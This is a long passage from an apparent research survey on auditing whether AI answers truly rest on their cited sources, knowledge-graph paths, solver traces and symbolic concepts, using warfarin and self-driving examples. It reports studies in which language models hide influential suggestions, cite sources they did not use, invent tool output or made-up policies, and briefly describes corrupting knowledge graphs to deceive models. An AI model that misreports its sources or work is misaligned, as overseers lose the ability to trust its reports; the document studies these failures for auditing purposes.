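Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89 to 100% of these claims, about as often as they did to claims taken from the passages, so citations did not help distinguish the two.

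Automated checks for support didn't help either. For Qwen2.5-7B, a standard checker gave claims from memory a higher average support score (0.329) than claims from the passages (0.214). Abbas and colleagues' explanation, that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with what it has written, fits ordinary use well but not this experiment, in which the researchers had edited the passages to disagree. None of the passages cited for the 35 claims from memory contained the date in the answer, so a person comparing the dates would have caught every one, but the checker was bad at noticing wrong dates. In ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory agree, even a perfect support check would pass the citation, because the citation would be correct.

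The rates also depend heavily on how the researchers edit the passages. At first they left the titles alone, so the true year still appeared in headings such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate was also higher for larger changes, at 16.3% when the false date was 120 to 200 years off compared with 4.6% when it was two to five years off. The test therefore partly measures how readily a model rejects an implausible source, which is often good judgement. More usefully, in about a quarter of cases the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave both the false date and the true one, with a warning that the source seemed wrong.

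### When memory and source agree

A passage about warfarin will usually agree with what the model learned in training, and then it is unclear what "the source produced the answer" means. Qwen2.5-7B could give the same value without the passages for 220 of its 425 claims. When Abbas and colleagues edited the passages to give a false value, the model still switched to it in 191 of those 220 cases.

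Removing the passages would suggest that those 191 answers did not depend on them, since the model could produce the same values without them. Editing the passages suggests that the answers did come from them. The two tests therefore disagree on about 45% of the claims. Both results are informative, because the model did not need the passages to produce the answer, but editing them could still change it.

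The right test depends on the purpose of the audit. If a hospital wants to know whether the next revision of the NHS page will change the advice its patients get from the model, it should edit the page and see whether the advice changes. A doctor who wants to know whether the model's advice independently confirms the page should remove the page and see whether the advice stays the same.

*ProvenAI* (2026) describes a system that tests the effect of removing each retrieved document. It reports this effect separately from whether the answer is right and whether the citations match the expected documents. This is better than a single score, but removing documents one at a time can miss joint effects. If two passages both contain the answer, removing either one changes nothing, even if removing both would make the model fail. A provenance polynomial records such alternatives as a sum. With a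 language model, an auditor has to find them by experiment, and five passages have 32 possible subsets.

Looking for signs of memory in the model's probabilities would take less work. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods that do this and found that the best ones measured how much the passages changed the model's probabilities at the disputed date. But at every setting they tried, more than half of the claims these methods flagged were false alarms. The methods mostly detect whether the model had already stored the fact, and in most cases where it had, its answer still followed the passages.

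### Frontier models

All these models except Command R+ are small. Planting words and changing facts don't require access to a model's weights, so an auditor could run both tests on a frontier model through its ordinary interface. The control would need separate runs, because such a model may answer differently each time.

Citation scores for frontier models often don't measure whether the cited source produced the answer. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a "citation faithfulness" score of 0.417, but this measures whether the cited passages support the answer. The paper infers that the model answered mainly from memory. That may be right, but a model that used the passages and cited them carelessly could get the same score.

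Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether information given to eleven frontier models caused their answers, using suggestions from a user instead of retrieved documents. They gave each model a question with a suggested answer and asked it to end its reply with a line naming any information it had relied on, or "none". They then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer but gave it again in at most one of the four reruns. They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer in at least three reruns, or had not followed the suggestion originally.

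| Model | Credited an influential suggestion | Credited one that was not influential |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |

Suggestions rarely changed these models' answers. They changed Opus 5.5's answer in 126 cases across 1,708 questions, each asked with a correct suggestion and a wrong one. When a suggestion did change the answer, most models usually did not disclose it. GPT-5 mini disclosed it more often, but it credited suggestions almost as often when they had made no difference.

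These rates may not carry over to retrieved documents, because they depend heavily on the type of source. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited only 8% of influential suggestions from a user, but 92% of influential answer keys placed in its instructions. Models may also misreport documents that contradict their training. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet conveyed such documents as written only about two-thirds of the time.

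Zhou and colleagues also trained four small open models to disclose what influenced their answers. They used the reruns to determine whether each piece of information had changed the answer, rewrote the last line of the model's reply to match, and trained the model on the result. For user suggestions, this raised balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential information) from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90, where guessing would score 0.50. On longer passages that argued for a wrong answer, one model improved from 0.66 to 0.77–0.84. Together with Khan and Bhuyan's result, this suggests that developers can train models to report their sources more accurately, but only if the training targets those reports. Zhou and colleagues still advise against relying on the reports alone in high-stakes settings, where an auditor should also rerun the model without each source.

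### Inside a model as it cites

The researchers in these experiments inferred causes from a model's outputs, whereas van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the point where it could add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant sentence in the prompt and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the relevant sentence was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". After writing "Kampala", the model tended to open a square bracket for a citation if the prompt included the relevant sentence, and to end the sentence with a full stop if it included the irrelevant one.

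The researchers then copied activations from one run into the other, one component at a time, to see which changed the model's preference between the bracket and the full stop. An early layer processed "Uganda" in the document, and later layers carried the result to "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, yet copying the activation at its word "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citing behaviour. Many components in the middle layers also contributed. Disrupting a single attention head removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but no component could reliably produce a citation by itself.

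The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most important, as they should have been if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. The model seemed to rely more on whether the document and the question named the same thing. When van Dort and Heuss amplified by 20% the components they had identified, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, with almost no change in the accuracy of its answers. An operator could therefore make a model cite more often without making it rely more on its sources.

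However, the design probably favours this conclusion. The irrelevant sentences were about other subjects, so a matching name was enough to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones. A sentence about Uganda that didn't name its capital would have been a harder test. The researchers also did not trace the components that produce the answer, which might overlap with those that produce the citation. They studied only one model, mostly with a single document in the prompt. If the finding holds more widely, it would help explain why a few planted words can change which source a model cites. It would also mean that a model might cite the Coumadin label for a claim about ibuprofen because both mention warfarin, even though the label's warning doesn't mention ibuprofen.

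### Paths through a knowledge graph

In the usual procedure for answering from a knowledge graph, which *LSP-RAG* (2026) describes, a program finds triples and puts them into a language model's prompt. A path through the graph looks like stronger evidence than a citation because each step is an explicit triple, but the executed trace ends at the prompt and doesn't show how the model produces its answer.

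Several well-known systems can show a path without establishing that it produced the answer. In *Reasoning on Graphs* (2023), a search finds paths that could yield an answer by majority vote, but the system passes them to a language model instead because some may be irrelevant. The system in *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) guarantees that every path it shows exists in the graph, but the guarantee doesn't cover the final answer, which a language model derives from those paths. In *Paths-over-Graph* (2024), if the search reaches its limit without finding enough information, the model may combine the paths with what it learned in training. A path shown beside such an answer could be accurate even if the answer doesn't rest on it.

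Corrupting the graph is a direct way to test whether the paths matter. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) did this with models that answered common-sense questions or recommended products. They trained each model on the original graph, froze its weights and then altered every triple. One method swapped relations between triples, another connected things that had not been linked, and a third deleted all but ten triples. They also trained a program to find replacement relations that made little sense to people but preserved the model's performance. They could corrupt the graph extensively with little or no loss of performance. Some of these models output their most heavily weighted paths as explanations, which are hard to believe if the models would have performed as well with nonsensical paths.

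That result may not apply to current systems. Raman and colleagues studied much older models that processed the graph with a dedicated network, whereas current models read the triples as text. The recent models in Canedo's experiment did much worse when unrelated triples replaced the relevant ones, so they used the graph. But this average result doesn't show whether the triples mattered to a particular answer. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) and *XGRAG* (2026) describe tools that test this by removing or altering parts of the graph for one question and observing what happens to the answer. Like other removal tests, they can miss a path that the model used if it could have produced the same answer without it.

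A developer who looks only at the answers might not notice that the graph no longer affects them. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026) cites a study by Ahmad and Khan in which switching off the graph search left the wording of the answers as accurate as before but removed all the traceable evidence.

### Programs, solvers and checklists

A solver's trace is faithful only for the steps the solver executed, and a language model may still misreport the result. Suppose the solver derives `bleeding_risk(warfarin, ibuprofen)` and the model tells a patient that ibuprofen "is usually fine for a day or two". The proof in the log is valid, but the model's advice does not follow from it.

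*When to Trust Tools?* (2026) describes a failure called "tool ignored", in which a model solving a maths problem gets the right result from a program but still gives a wrong final answer. Other failures occur when a tool returns nothing usable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, set up 1,024 such cases. In 14.1% of responses, the model either gave a value that the tool's output couldn't support or declined by citing a made-up policy or limitation. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error, and reached 45.3% when the tool reported success but returned a missing, corrupted or outdated value. A model may also present invented output as if it had run code, as in a conversation reported in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), in which a user had asked for the result of some code. An auditor should therefore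 take the trace from the software that runs the tools, not from the model's account of what it ran.

When several agents work together, even a complete log can mislead an auditor who doesn't trace it back to its start. In a case from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), one agent wrote down statistics with a citation that did not support them, and a second agent copied both into the final report. The second agent accurately reproduced its source, which was the first agent's note rather than the cited document.

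Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested whether a model's answer depends on its intermediate steps, using tasks in which those steps fully determine the answer. In one task, the model marks a student's chemistry answer against a list of six to eight true-or-false items, then gives a total score. In another, it traces the values of variables through a short program, then gives the output. The researchers edited the list or the trace and asked for the answer again. A simple calculation gives the right answer after any edit, so they could check whether the model had followed the edited steps.

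The table gives results for five Qwen3 models. "Before" is the share of cases where the answer matched the model's own steps, and "both" is the share where it also matched the edited steps.

| Parameters | Chemistry, before | Chemistry, both | Program, before | Program, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 92% | 68% | 48% | 16% |
| 8 billion | 63% | 52% | 55% | 30% |
| 14 billion | 82% | 67% | 54% | 22% |
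| 32 billion | 85% | 75% | 66% | 24% |
| 235 billion | 83% | 70% | 74% | 16% |

The largest model's output matched its own trace of the program 74% of the time, but matched both the original and the edited trace only 16% of the time. The model could probably work out the output from the program itself, which was still in the prompt. Ignoring a trace because it no longer fits the program may be sensible, but then the trace doesn't explain the answer. In the chemistry task, the model needs the list to calculate the score, and the larger models followed the edits much more often.

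Across the 12 models in the study, introducing a mistake into correct steps usually changed the answer more reliably than repairing a mistake did. A doctor who corrects one item on a model's checklist may therefore find that the recommendation doesn't change accordingly. Some of the difference may come from the choice of cases, since every repair concerned a case the model had already got wrong.

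Telling the models more firmly to follow the steps helped only a little. Results improved much more when the model passed the finished list to an ordinary program, which calculated the answer. The same remedy suits the warfarin system. If ordinary software prints the solver's verdict on the patient's screen, the model cannot reword it. The hospital can still let the model add an explanation below, but should treat only the verdict as part of the executed trace.

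### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors can examine this text. It can leave out steps that the model used and include steps that it didn't need. Arora and colleagues found that a model used neurons for "Texas" without ever writing the word. In Somov and colleagues' experiment, the program traces often had little control over the output, though Qwen3's built-in reasoning was turned off, so the result concerns steps in a fixed format and not free-form reasoning. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model to acknowledge in its reasoning when a user's suggestion was influencing its answer. After training, the model acknowledged 80% of influential suggestions in its reasoning, but also 32% of those that had made no difference. Its final answers disclosed the influence no better than chance. Written reasoning can therefore contain useful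 clues that are missing from the answer, but an auditor should test them by changing the prompt or the steps.

### Rules extracted from a trained network

The rules that d'Avila Garcez proposes to extract from a trained network are another after-the-fact trace. Researchers usually measure their fidelity as the share of test cases in which the rules and the network give the same output. If $f$ is the network, $R$ is the set of rules and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the test cases, then

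$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[R(x_i) = f(x_i)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. The formula compares the rules with the network and not with the truth, so rules that reproduce all of the network's mistakes get a perfect score.

A high fidelity score can be nearly useless. If a network warns about 2% of drug combinations, a rule that never warns has a fidelity of 98%. An auditor should therefore ask for separate scores for the combinations the network warns about and those it doesn't.

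The choice of test cases also limits what the score can show. Suppose every patient on warfarin in a hospital's records is over 65, and every patient over 65 takes warfarin. The rules "warn if the patient takes warfarin" and "warn if the patient is over 65" will then have the same fidelity on these records, although they disagree about a 40-year-old on warfarin. The auditor can tell the rules apart by testing the network on invented patients, provided someone thinks to include patients who meet only one of the two conditions.

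Even rules that match a network on every possible input may not describe how it works. The sum of the first $n$ odd numbers is always $n^2$, so $1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4^2$. If one program added up the odd numbers and another multiplied $n$ by itself, comparing their outputs would not show which was which. Disabling multiplication while they ran would, because it would stop only one of them. Arora and colleagues similarly tested their circuits by disabling neurons, whereas a fidelity score is measured without changing the network.

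LIME, a popular method for explaining single predictions, makes many small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that this formula describes how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, but not the mechanism that produced the output.

For some purposes, a good description of behaviour is enough. A regulator may not care how a system reaches its advice, as long as the extracted rules predict that advice well on realistic cases. A hospital could also replace the network with the rules, and their trace would then record the steps that produced the advice. The hospital could use the fidelity score to estimate how often the rules' advice would differ from the network's.

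## Whether symbols mean what their labels say

An engine can apply its rules correctly and still mislead readers of its trace if a symbol's meaning doesn't match its label. In many hybrid systems, a neural network decides whether a symbol such as "takes warfarin" applies to a patient. Sceptics object that such a system is no easier to audit than an ordinary network, because the way the network assigns symbols is still opaque.

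The objection matters because training often fails to give symbols their intended meanings, and tests of the system's answers may not reveal this.

### A car that takes pedestrians for red lights

When people write a logic program by hand, they decide what each symbol means. In a hybrid system, people may name one of the network's outputs "pedestrian", but training determines what that output responds to. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) give a systematic account of what they call reasoning shortcuts, where a system obeys its rules and gives right answers using symbols with unintended meanings.

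In a later guide to the subject, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a self-driving car whose network looks at an image from the dashboard camera and outputs a probability for "pedestrian" and another for "red light". A rule then decides what the car does:

$$\text{stop} \iff \text{pedestrian} \lor \text{red light}.$$

Each training image comes with the right action but no list of what is in the picture, because such lists are expensive to make. Suppose the network learns to switch on "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and never switches on "pedestrian". The car still stops whenever it should. More images wouldn't help, even if they covered every combination of lights and pedestrians, because the right and wrong readings lead to the same action in all of them.

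Now an engineer puts the same network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

| On the road | Network's symbol | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule | Right action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | go | go | go |
| Red light | red light | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | go | **stop** |
| Both | red light | stop | go | **stop** |

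The ambulance drives at the pedestrian, and its trace shows a plausible reason: the light is red, this is an emergency, and ambulances may pass red lights in an emergency. The trace was already wrong under the ordinary rule, when the car stopped for a child on an empty road and the trace recorded a red light. Formal verification wouldn't have caught the problem. An engineer could prove that the ambulance always stops when "pedestrian" is on, and the proof would be valid because that symbol never turns on.

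Marconato and colleagues point out that the faulty car is as accurate as a correct one while the rules stay the same. A shortcut is therefore acceptable to someone who only wants right answers under those rules, but not to an auditor who wants to know what an answer was based on.

### Reading every digit as 0

Marra and colleagues give an example in which training provides even less information. A network reads three images of handwritten digits, and the only feedback is that the first digit plus the second should equal the third. If $f(x)$ is the network's reading of image $x$, training asks for

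$$f(x_1) + f(x_2) = f(x_3).$$

The system receives no labels for the individual digits. A network that classifies every image as 0 always satisfies the equation, since 0 + 0 = 0, so training does not correct the error.

Few other wrong readings fit the examples. Suppose the examples cover every sum up to 9 and the network reads all images of the same digit alike. It must then read 0 as 0, 2 as twice its reading of 1, and so on up to 9. It can't read 1 as 2 or more, because it would then have to read 9 as at least 18, which isn't a digit. So it either reads every digit as 0 or reads every digit correctly, and one image labelled "1" would be enough to choose between these possibilities.

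In the usual version of this task, the system learns the actual sum. Reading everything as 0 then fails, but other shortcuts can work if there are few examples. Marconato and colleagues consider a system with only two examples, an image of 4 and 5 labeled 9 and an image of 3 and 2 labeled 5. A network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both answers right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, removes every shortcut. The first forces the network to read 5 correctly, and the other sums then determine the remaining digits.

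*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes readings that satisfy the rules trivially, such as the zeros, from readings that amount to a different interpretation of the rules, such as the car's. A person looking at a few traces would notice the zeros at once, but readings of 4, 1, 3 and 6 look like ordinary digits, so someone would have to compare them with the images to notice a problem.

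### Counting the meanings that fit

Both examples raise the question of identifiability, which is whether the right answers leave only one possible meaning for each symbol. Let $g$ be the true values of the concepts in an input, such as "pedestrian: yes, red light: no". Let $\beta$ be the rules, which turn such values into an answer, and let $\alpha$ be the translation from the true values to the ones the network outputs. The system gets every training answer right if

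$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}.$$

The intended translation, $\alpha(g) = g$, always satisfies this condition. Any other translation that does so is a reasoning shortcut.

The car can encounter four combinations of pedestrian and red light. Only the combination with no pedestrian and no red light leads to "go", so the network has to get that one right. The other three lead to "stop", and the network can output any of these three in place of each other. That makes $3^3 = 27$ translations, of which 26 are shortcuts. If we add "green light" as a third concept, and the car may go only when it sees a green light, no pedestrian and no red light, then seven of the eight combinations lead to "stop" and the number of shortcuts rises to $7^7 - 1 = 823{,}542$.

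Marconato and colleagues report a theorem guaranteeing that, if the count is zero, a network that fits the answers perfectly has learned the intended concepts. The theorem assumes that the input determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that the system's answer becomes less certain when the network spreads probability across concept values that lead to different answers. If the count is above zero, even unlimited data of the same kind isn't enough to determine what the symbols mean.

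The number of possible shortcuts depends on the network as well as the rules. When the task is to say whether two handwritten bits differ, a network that reads both bits at once has 15 possible shortcuts. Making it read each bit separately leaves only one, which is to swap 0 and 1 throughout.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes a program that checks whether a set of rules allows only the intended meanings. In the paper's introductory example, four outputs must stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, with the first and last adding up to 3 and the middle two also adding up to 3. Eight orders satisfy these rules. The paper states that fixing the second output as 1 reduces the eight to four, but it leaves only two, because the third output must then be 2, and 0 and 3 can fill the remaining places in either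 order.

An engineer can run this check before training but has to write down the intended meanings first. The problem is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as proving that a long list of conditions, like those for the hospital's painkillers, can't all hold at once. The check may be manageable for a short set of clinical rules.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

A network may not learn a shortcut even when one exists. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) tests how often trained systems assign symbols correctly on tasks that permit shortcuts. In one task, the system adds two handwritten digits after training only on certain even-even and odd-odd pairs. In another, it chooses safe actions for a car based on computer-generated traffic scenes. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's positive readings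 that are correct with the share of true cases it catches.

| System | Digits: answers | Digits: symbols | Driving: answers | Driving: symbols | Emergency driving: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

DeepProbLog, which feeds a network's readings into a probabilistic logic program, got nearly all the sums right while misreading nearly all the digits and using only about half of the ten. Almost all its traces were false, but someone who checked only the sums would have had little reason to doubt them. In the driving task, its answers became much worse once the emergency rules applied, as expected from the ambulance example.

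The researchers chose these tasks because they allow shortcuts, so the scores don't show how common shortcuts are in products that people use. Marconato and colleagues say this is hard to gauge, although the research literature contains many cases from systems trained in the standard way.

### Concept bottleneck models

The third system in the table is a concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. One part of the model scores the input on named concepts, and another computes the answer from those scores, usually as a weighted sum. Unlike most hybrid systems, concept bottleneck models are typically trained with labels for the concepts themselves.

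A hospital's model might read a patient's scanned notes, score "takes warfarin" and "takes an NSAID" between 0 and 1, and warn the pharmacist whenever

$$4\,c_{\text{warfarin}} + 4\,c_{\text{NSAID}} - 6 > 0.$$

Suppose a smudge on the page leads the model to score warfarin at 0.2 and the NSAID at 0.9. The sum is −1.6, so the model gives no warning. A pharmacist who can read the smudged word can change 0.2 to 1 without knowing anything about the network that misread the page. The sum then becomes 1.6, and the warning appears.

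The weights in this formula also come from training, so a model can learn a wrong rule as well as wrong concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe joint reasoning shortcuts, in which the two together give right answers. In their example, a model is trained to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, using data that never pair an even first digit with an odd second one. The model could read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, then subtract the second reading from the first. This correctly gives 0 for two even or two odd digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1, which is not a valid answer.

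Concept labels help, but they don't guarantee that the model learns the right rule. Labelling only some concepts can also leave the rest ambiguous. The bottleneck model in the digit task had 100 labelled examples, which covered only the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9. Its symbol score of 0.44 was far better than DeepProbLog's 0.06, but still too low for anyone to rely on its traces.

### Leakage

A concept's score can also carry information beyond what its name describes, which is called leakage. Suppose the hospital's advice should depend on age, but the designers left age off the list of concepts. If they train all parts of the model together, it can lower its error by scoring "takes warfarin" at 0.95 for patients over 65 who take the drug and at 0.75 for younger ones. Both scores look like a "yes". If the second part of the model gives a stronger warning above 0.85, it has learned to infer the patient's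 age from the warfarin score.

The trace then shows warfarin as the reason the patient got the stronger warning, when the reason was age. Corrections also have the wrong effect. If a pharmacist sets the score to 1 to confirm that a 40-year-old takes warfarin, the model gives the advice meant for someone over 65.

One way to measure leakage is to ask how much the scores $\hat c$ reveal about the answer $y$ to someone who already knows the true values $c$ of the concepts. Information theory writes this as

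$$I(\hat c;\, y \mid c).$$

Leakage is zero if the scores add no information about the answer beyond the true concept values. Suppose half of the patients on warfarin are over 65 and the choice of warning depends only on age. A warfarin score that also reveals whether a patient is over 65 then leaks one bit, as much as a separate yes-or-no entry for "over 65". Researchers can estimate leakage by training one model to predict the answer from the scores and another to predict it from the true concept values, then comparing their accuracy.

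The benchmark's bottleneck model added digits with an F1 score of 0.89, although its F1 score for the symbols was only 0.44. Its symbol outputs therefore carried useful information that their names didn't describe. Either leakage or a joint shortcut that consistently misnames digits could explain this, and the two F1 scores don't distinguish between them.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before computing the answer would stop the leak in the example, because 0.95 and 0.75 would both become 1. But it would also discard real uncertainty about a smudged word. A model with many concepts could still encode age by wrongly turning on "takes misoprostol" for older patients, although a pharmacist could catch that by checking the patient's medicines. Designers can also train the concept part first and freeze it, so that later training can't teach it to pass on extra information. The scores may still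 reflect age by accident, for example if older patients have longer and messier medication lists. Adding "over 65" as a concept is the better remedy here, but somebody has to know that it is missing.

### Facts and questions taken from text

Many hybrid systems use a language model to extract their symbols from documents. The model can write a false triple, miss a true one, treat two things as one, or drop a condition. For example, reducing the NHS's advice on paracetamol to (paracetamol, safe with, warfarin) omits the limit on the dose.

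Merging two things can be harder to spot. Voltarol is a British brand name that has covered both a diclofenac gel and diclofenac tablets. Suppose a model reads the leaflet for the gel and writes the triple (Voltarol, is a, topical diclofenac). The 70-year-old on warfarin has a prescription for the tablets, which the record lists simply as "Voltarol". HL7's rule requires no special precautions for topical diclofenac, so the engine produces this trace:

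```
no_special_precautions(patient, Voltarol)
├── takes(patient, warfarin)        patient's record
├── takes(patient, Voltarol)        patient's record
└── topicalDiclofenac(Voltarol)     leaflet for Voltarol gel
```

Each fact has a source, and the conclusion follows from the facts. A reviewer who compares the triple with the leaflet will find that the leaflet does describe a gel. For the tablets, the rule should have returned "use only if benefit outweighs risk". Separate codes for the gel and the tablets would prevent this particular error, as long as the model that reads the leaflet uses them.

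A missing triple may leave even less to examine than a false one. If nobody has recorded that a certain drug is an NSAID, the engine finds no interaction and issues no warning, so there is no derivation to read. A program can list every answer that used a false triple, but to find the answers affected by a missing one, the hospital would have to add it and rerun past cases.

The usual scores for extraction are precision, the share of extracted triples that are correct, and recall, the share of the facts in the text that the model extracted. Neither measures how much harm an error can do. A graph with 100,000 triples and 99% precision contains 1,000 false ones. One may concern a drug that nobody takes, while another may change the advice for every patient prescribed Voltarol.

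Translating a question into logic can fail in similar ways. Suppose a daughter writes that her mother stopped taking warfarin yesterday and asks whether she can have ibuprofen. A language model translates this as "the patient does not take warfarin", and the engine correctly derives that there is no interaction. But warfarin keeps slowing clotting for several days after the last dose. The translation is literally true, and the daughter would probably not notice the problem if she checked it in English. The problem arises because the engine's vocabulary has no symbol for a drug the patient has just stopped taking.

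Language models can also invent the symbols themselves. Marconato and colleagues describe 2025 work by Stein and colleagues on "symbol hallucinations". When prompted to name concepts and write programs that used them, language models produced poorly grounded symbols that still led to highly accurate answers. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, but the cause is different because the model has no fixed set of rules to satisfy.

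### Pinning the meanings down

The sceptics are right that the network that assigns the symbols is still opaque, but the opacity may be easier to deal with there. Anyone can tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, but few people can say what a neuron in the middle of a language model should be doing.

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts during training. In the worst case, engineers would have to label every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new yes-or-no concept. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tried to make do with very few labels. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers $z$ and computes a prototype $\mu_c$ for each concept $c$, the average of the lists for its labelled examples. It then assigns concepts by distance:

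$$p(c \mid x) \propto e^{-\lVert z - \mu_c\rVert^2}.$$

During training, the rules can move an image's list towards one prototype or another, but the labelled examples anchor what each prototype stands for.

With one labelled image per digit, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's symbol score on the digit task from 0.04 to 0.96. Labelling every image of a 4 or a 9 without using prototypes gave a score of 0.01. On a task with coloured shapes, prototypes raised the score from 0.25 to 0.94. The score fell to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example and to 0.42 when two had none.

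Real driving images were much harder. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 images for 21 concepts, but the symbol score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, with large differences between runs. The method assumes that images of the same concept form a cluster, which is plausible for handwritten digits but much less so for "obstacle" in a busy street. A language or vision model could supply more labels cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues cite evidence that such models can fail to recognise even some basic visual concepts.

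Engineers can also add rules that exclude unwanted meanings. If the car's rules forbid a light from being red and green at once, a network that labels pedestrians as red lights will violate them when a pedestrian appears at a green light. This method requires no concept labels, but it works only if somebody thinks of the rule and the training data include such scenes. For addition there is no sensible rule to add, so Marconato and colleagues suggest training on several tasks at once.

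They are not quite right that learning both the sum and the product of 4 and 5, and of 3 and 2, leaves only the intended reading, because swapping 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 changes neither the sums nor the products. If the system also learns which digit in each pair is larger, that rules out the swaps too. Shortcuts are easy to overlook even with only four digits, which is a good reason to count them with a program.

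If an ambiguity remains, the system can at least report it. Marconato (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, found that hybrid systems tend to be overconfident about the concepts they predict. The paper proposes training several networks that all give right answers, while rewarding them for interpreting the symbols differently. One network may mistake pedestrians for red lights and another may do the reverse, while both recognise green lights. Averaging their outputs makes the system uncertain about "pedestrian" and "red light" but not about "green light". According to Marconato and colleagues, five to ten networks are enough in practice. The method shows people which symbols to distrust and where a few labels would help most, though it doesn't correct what the symbols mean.

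A single ordinary network usually can't express this kind of doubt, because it gives each concept its own independent probability. Suppose two bits must differ, but the system has no way to determine which one is 1. Giving each bit an independent 50% chance of being 1 puts half of the probability on the bits being equal, which is impossible. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a network that fills in the concepts step by step, so that one can depend on another. On real driving images, its confidence in its symbols was much closer to its accuracy than DeepProbLog's was.

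People can correct symbols while the system is in use, as the pharmacist did with the smudged word. This is easy when a correction takes a few seconds, but it fixes one case at a time unless engineers use the corrections for further training. It also requires someone to check the symbols, and when a car stops for a pedestrian, its passengers have no reason to check whether it reported a red light instead.

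Researchers could also apply interpretability methods to the network that assigns the symbols. A common tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept in a network's activations. Sawant and Krejčí warn that a probe can show that information is present without showing how the network uses it. If the car's network represented pedestrians and red lights separately in its early layers but merged them later, a probe on the early layers would give false reassurance. To learn what controls the "red light" output, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the output changes, as Arora and colleagues did with their circuits. That takes skilled work on each network, and engineers would have to repeat it after retraining.

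A simpler test is to show the network labelled pictures and check its symbols instead of the car's actions. If it takes every pedestrian for a red light, one picture of a pedestrian on an empty road will reveal the mistake. If it does so for only 5% of pedestrians, an auditor needs 59 randomly chosen pictures of pedestrians to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. Repairing it may take many more labels than finding it. If the network has swapped two concepts but still distinguishes them, engineers can sometimes just rename the outputs. Renaming won't help a network that reads every digit as 0, or a car that uses one symbol for both pedestrians and red lights.

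## Whether hybrid systems help people find errors in practice

So far, researchers have tested the records that hybrid systems keep more thoroughly than they have tested how well people use those records to find errors. An auditor who doubts a symbol can test it on labelled pictures, but a pharmacist with a patient waiting usually has only the system's answer and whatever record comes with it. Even if that record is complete, or the system is more accurate than a plain model, the pharmacist may not catch more of its mistakes.

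### What a complete record contains

*Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) describes an engine that explains possible diagnoses. An existing program first scores how well a patient's data match a knowledge graph's entries on dengue, malaria and influenza. The engine, which uses no language model, turns those scores and the underlying observations into facts, applies fixed rules to them and writes a report. The report may recommend an urgent review or a test, but it can recommend a test to confirm a disease only if the relevant observation is missing and a list reviewed by clinicians links the test to that observation.

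Das and colleagues examined the output for 11,289 patients, 6,720 from public dengue and malaria datasets and the rest from an influenza dataset. Each patient had one trace for each of three diseases, for a total of 33,867. Every trace contained a list of facts and a report. All 1.7 million rows of evidence led to a source file in the engine's package, and all 203,202 pairs of numbers that should have matched did.

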